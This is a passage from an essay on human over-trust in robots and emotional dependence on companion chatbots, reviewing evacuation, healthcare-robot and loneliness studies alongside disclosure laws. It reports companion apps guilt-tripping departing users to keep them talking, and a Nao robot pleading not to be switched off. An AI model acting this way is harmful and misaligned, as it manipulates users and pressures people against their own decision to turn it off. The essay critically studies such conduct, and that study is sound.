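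### Following a robot that has already failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known experiment on over-trust, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, in an office building at Georgia Tech. They asked participants to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. The robot led some people straight there, but first took others into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the participants read in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

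All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. The researchers also tried more serious failures with smaller groups, including trials in which the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down. According to R&D World, 37 of the 42 people in the whole project followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. Some followed it even when it directed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

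Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) that people seem to think such robots know more about the world than they do. His team suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, however, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

This is alarming, but it doesn't show that people followed the robot because they saw it as a partner. They may have thought the building's managers had installed it and knew which exits were safe. They may also have guessed they were in no danger, since they knew they were in some kind of study. A lit arrow pointing to the back exit might have misled just as many people. To find out what the robot added, the researchers would have needed a group that saw only the arrow.

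People sometimes defer to robots outside emergencies too. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants picked out enemy fighters and civilians in a simulation and changed their identifications when a robot disagreed, although it disagreed at random. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants considered cases in which a healthcare robot in a family home contradicted a person's memory. They were more likely to trust the robot, and most often explained the conflict by supposing that the person had forgotten or overlooked something.

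Believing the robot over the person is not always a mistake. Suppose a man says he has taken his evening pill and his robot says he hasn't. If his memory is right 90 per cent of the time and the robot's record 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, then exactly one of them is right when they disagree. The probability that it is the robot is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68.

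If the robot's record is right only 80 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.31, and his daughter should believe him instead. Her decision should depend on how often the record is right, and ascribing to the robot the goal of keeping her father healthy gives her no information about that. Since a second dose may be more dangerous than a missed one, she should also check the pill box.

### Dependence on companion machines

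Freire and colleagues point out that AI systems differ from most things people anthropomorphize because people also act on what these systems suggest. People who name their cars, for example, don't ask them for personal advice. The recent evidence on emotional dependence comes mainly from chatbots, which have no bodies but have very large numbers of users.

In 2025 Cathy Fang and her colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, working with OpenAI, reported a four-week experiment with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, whichever version they had.

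Random assignment lets us compare the effects of the different versions, but participants chose how much to use them. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people may also use a chatbot more. A cautious reading is that heavy use is a warning sign either way. An owner who talks to her robot for three hours every evening may have a problem that the robot did not cause and cannot solve.

Evidence about how companion apps keep people talking is more direct. Also in 2025, Julian De Freitas and his colleagues at Harvard Business School collected 1,200 goodbyes from users of popular companion apps. In more than a third of cases, the app replied manipulatively, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation longer, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

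This resembles Nao's plea, except that a company may earn money when a user stays, whereas Horstmann and colleagues gained nothing when a student left the robot on. The results also show why time spent with a companion is a poor measure of its benefit, since people may stay because they are annoyed.

### Whether robot companionship rests on a false belief

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow criticized robot companionship in a 2002 article about robot dogs. He argued that owners can benefit much from a robot pet only if they deceive themselves into thinking that it is fond of them, or at least capable of fondness. Sparrow thought that people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that manufacturers who encourage the delusion therefore act wrongly, even if their customers are happy.

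The reply is that most owners are not deluded but knowingly playing along, as Clark and Fischer think Beth was when she returned the robot's toast. Some evidence about owners of AIBO, a robot dog, supports this. Kahn and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 3,000 posts in online AIBO forums. Members called AIBO a technology in 75 per cent of cases, ascribed mental states to it in 60 per cent and described it as a social being in 59 per cent. If these percentages refer to the same set of members, at least 35 per cent must have both called it a technology and ascribed mental states to it. One owner, who had evidently not forgotten that his AIBO was a machine, wrote that the technology had first fascinated him but that he now cared about the robot "as a pal". Only 12 per cent said anything that granted AIBO moral standing.

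However, a person can know that AIBO is a machine with motors and still believe that it misses her, which is the kind of belief that worries Sparrow. Of the children who met Robovie, 14 per cent said it was alive, 48 per cent said it was not, and 38 per cent would not choose either answer. One called it "half living, half not", and children who think this are not clearly deceived or clearly pretending.

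A third possibility may be "sociomorphing", described in research that Freire and colleagues mention, in which people perceive social abilities that a machine really has without supposing that these are human. When an owner says "excuse me" to a robot that reacts to her voice and moves aside, she needn't be pretending or mistaken. This account is convincing for polite coordination but less so for someone who feels loved by a robot, unless the robot really can love them in some way of its own.

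Better evidence could help decide between the two sides, because they make different predictions. If companionship depends on a false belief, correcting the belief should take away much of the comfort. If people are knowingly pretending, the correction should make little difference, just as a reader can enjoy a novel after learning how the author planned it. Researchers could recruit people who have lived with a talking robot for six months and explain to a random half of them how it produces its affectionate remarks. The other half would get an equally long explanation of its battery. The researchers would check that everyone had understood, and a month later ask how much comfort the robot gave them.

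Researchers could also ask people to bet. Suppose an owner says that her robot misses her when she is at work. Researchers could offer her money for correctly predicting whether it behaves differently when she is away than when she is asleep upstairs. She will bet that it does if she believes what she said, but not if she is only playing along. If her bet shows that she believes it, Sparrow is right about her, though he may not be right about other owners.

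The answer will probably differ between groups. Small children and people with dementia may be unable to tell the pretence from the facts, and Sparrow's objection is strongest for them. But a manufacturer can still be at fault when users know the facts. A person can understand that a companion app has no feelings and still stay for another ten minutes because it made her feel guilty, which is manipulation even if she has no false belief.

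### Telling people that it is a machine

The simplest remedy is to tell people what they are dealing with. This helps a great deal when they could mistake a machine for a person, which was Dennett's worry when he called for a ban on counterfeit people, but much less when the machine is visibly a robot. The students in the switch-off experiment knew that Nao was a robot and had been shown its power button, yet 13 of them left it on when it pleaded. Even specific warnings can fail. In the emergency study, people followed the robot even after hearing that it had broken down.

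How people describe a robot can still affect the sense of joint control. In the 2024 experiment, calling iCub a mechanical artefact removed that sense, which suggests that disclosure can work but may take away some of the benefits of coordination. In the 2026 experiment, where the robot moved with human timing, telling people that it was following a program had no detectable effect of this kind.

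Several laws now require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know this, unless it is obvious to a reasonably observant person. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. It also requires that users known to be minors be reminded at least every three hours that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 included reminders that the user is talking to an AI and a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use. A wheeled robot that fetches tea is so obviously a machine that the European law may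 not require a notice, but its owner might still be wrong about whether it worries about her.

### Showing what the robot has perceived

An owner needs to know what her robot has and hasn't noticed, because people often misjudge this, a difficulty Thellman and Ziemke call the perceptual belief problem. But people won't necessarily trust a robot less when it explains itself. In *Who Should I Believe?*, participants over-trusted a healthcare robot whether its communication was low or high in transparency.

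More information may make a robot seem more authoritative. It can correct over-trust only if it bears on the particular claim someone is about to rely on. If a robot tells a man's daughter, "I recorded no pill at eight o'clock," she could take this to mean that he didn't take his pill. If it instead says, "My camera could not see the pill box between seven and nine," she can tell that the robot has no evidence against her father's memory. Researchers could test whether the second statement makes people believe the robot less when it is wrong without making them ignore it when it is right.

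An apology or a promise can restore people's trust in a robot without making it any better at its task. In simulated evacuations, people became willing to follow a robot again after it had made a mistake if it apologized or promised to do better just as it asked for their trust.

### Making robots less human-like

The evidence suggests that giving robots plainer bodies and voices would do less than one might expect to keep people from trusting them too much. Holbrook and colleagues found that people trusted the most human-like of their virtual robots only modestly more than the least human-like. Whether a robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference to trust.

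*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* reports two studies in which people trusted a robot more when it seemed competent or warm. Human-like design features did not change either effect, but both traits mattered more to people who *perceived* the robot as human-like. Designers control a robot's features but not how people perceive it, so removing its face may not stop people from responding to what it does.

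In the switch-off experiment, making Nao generally less sociable did not clearly affect whether people switched it off, whereas a single plea did. Leaving out such pleas may therefore do more good than making the whole robot less sociable. For example, if its owner is about to switch it off while it is carrying a full cup to the table, the robot can say that it is holding the cup rather than that it is afraid of the dark.
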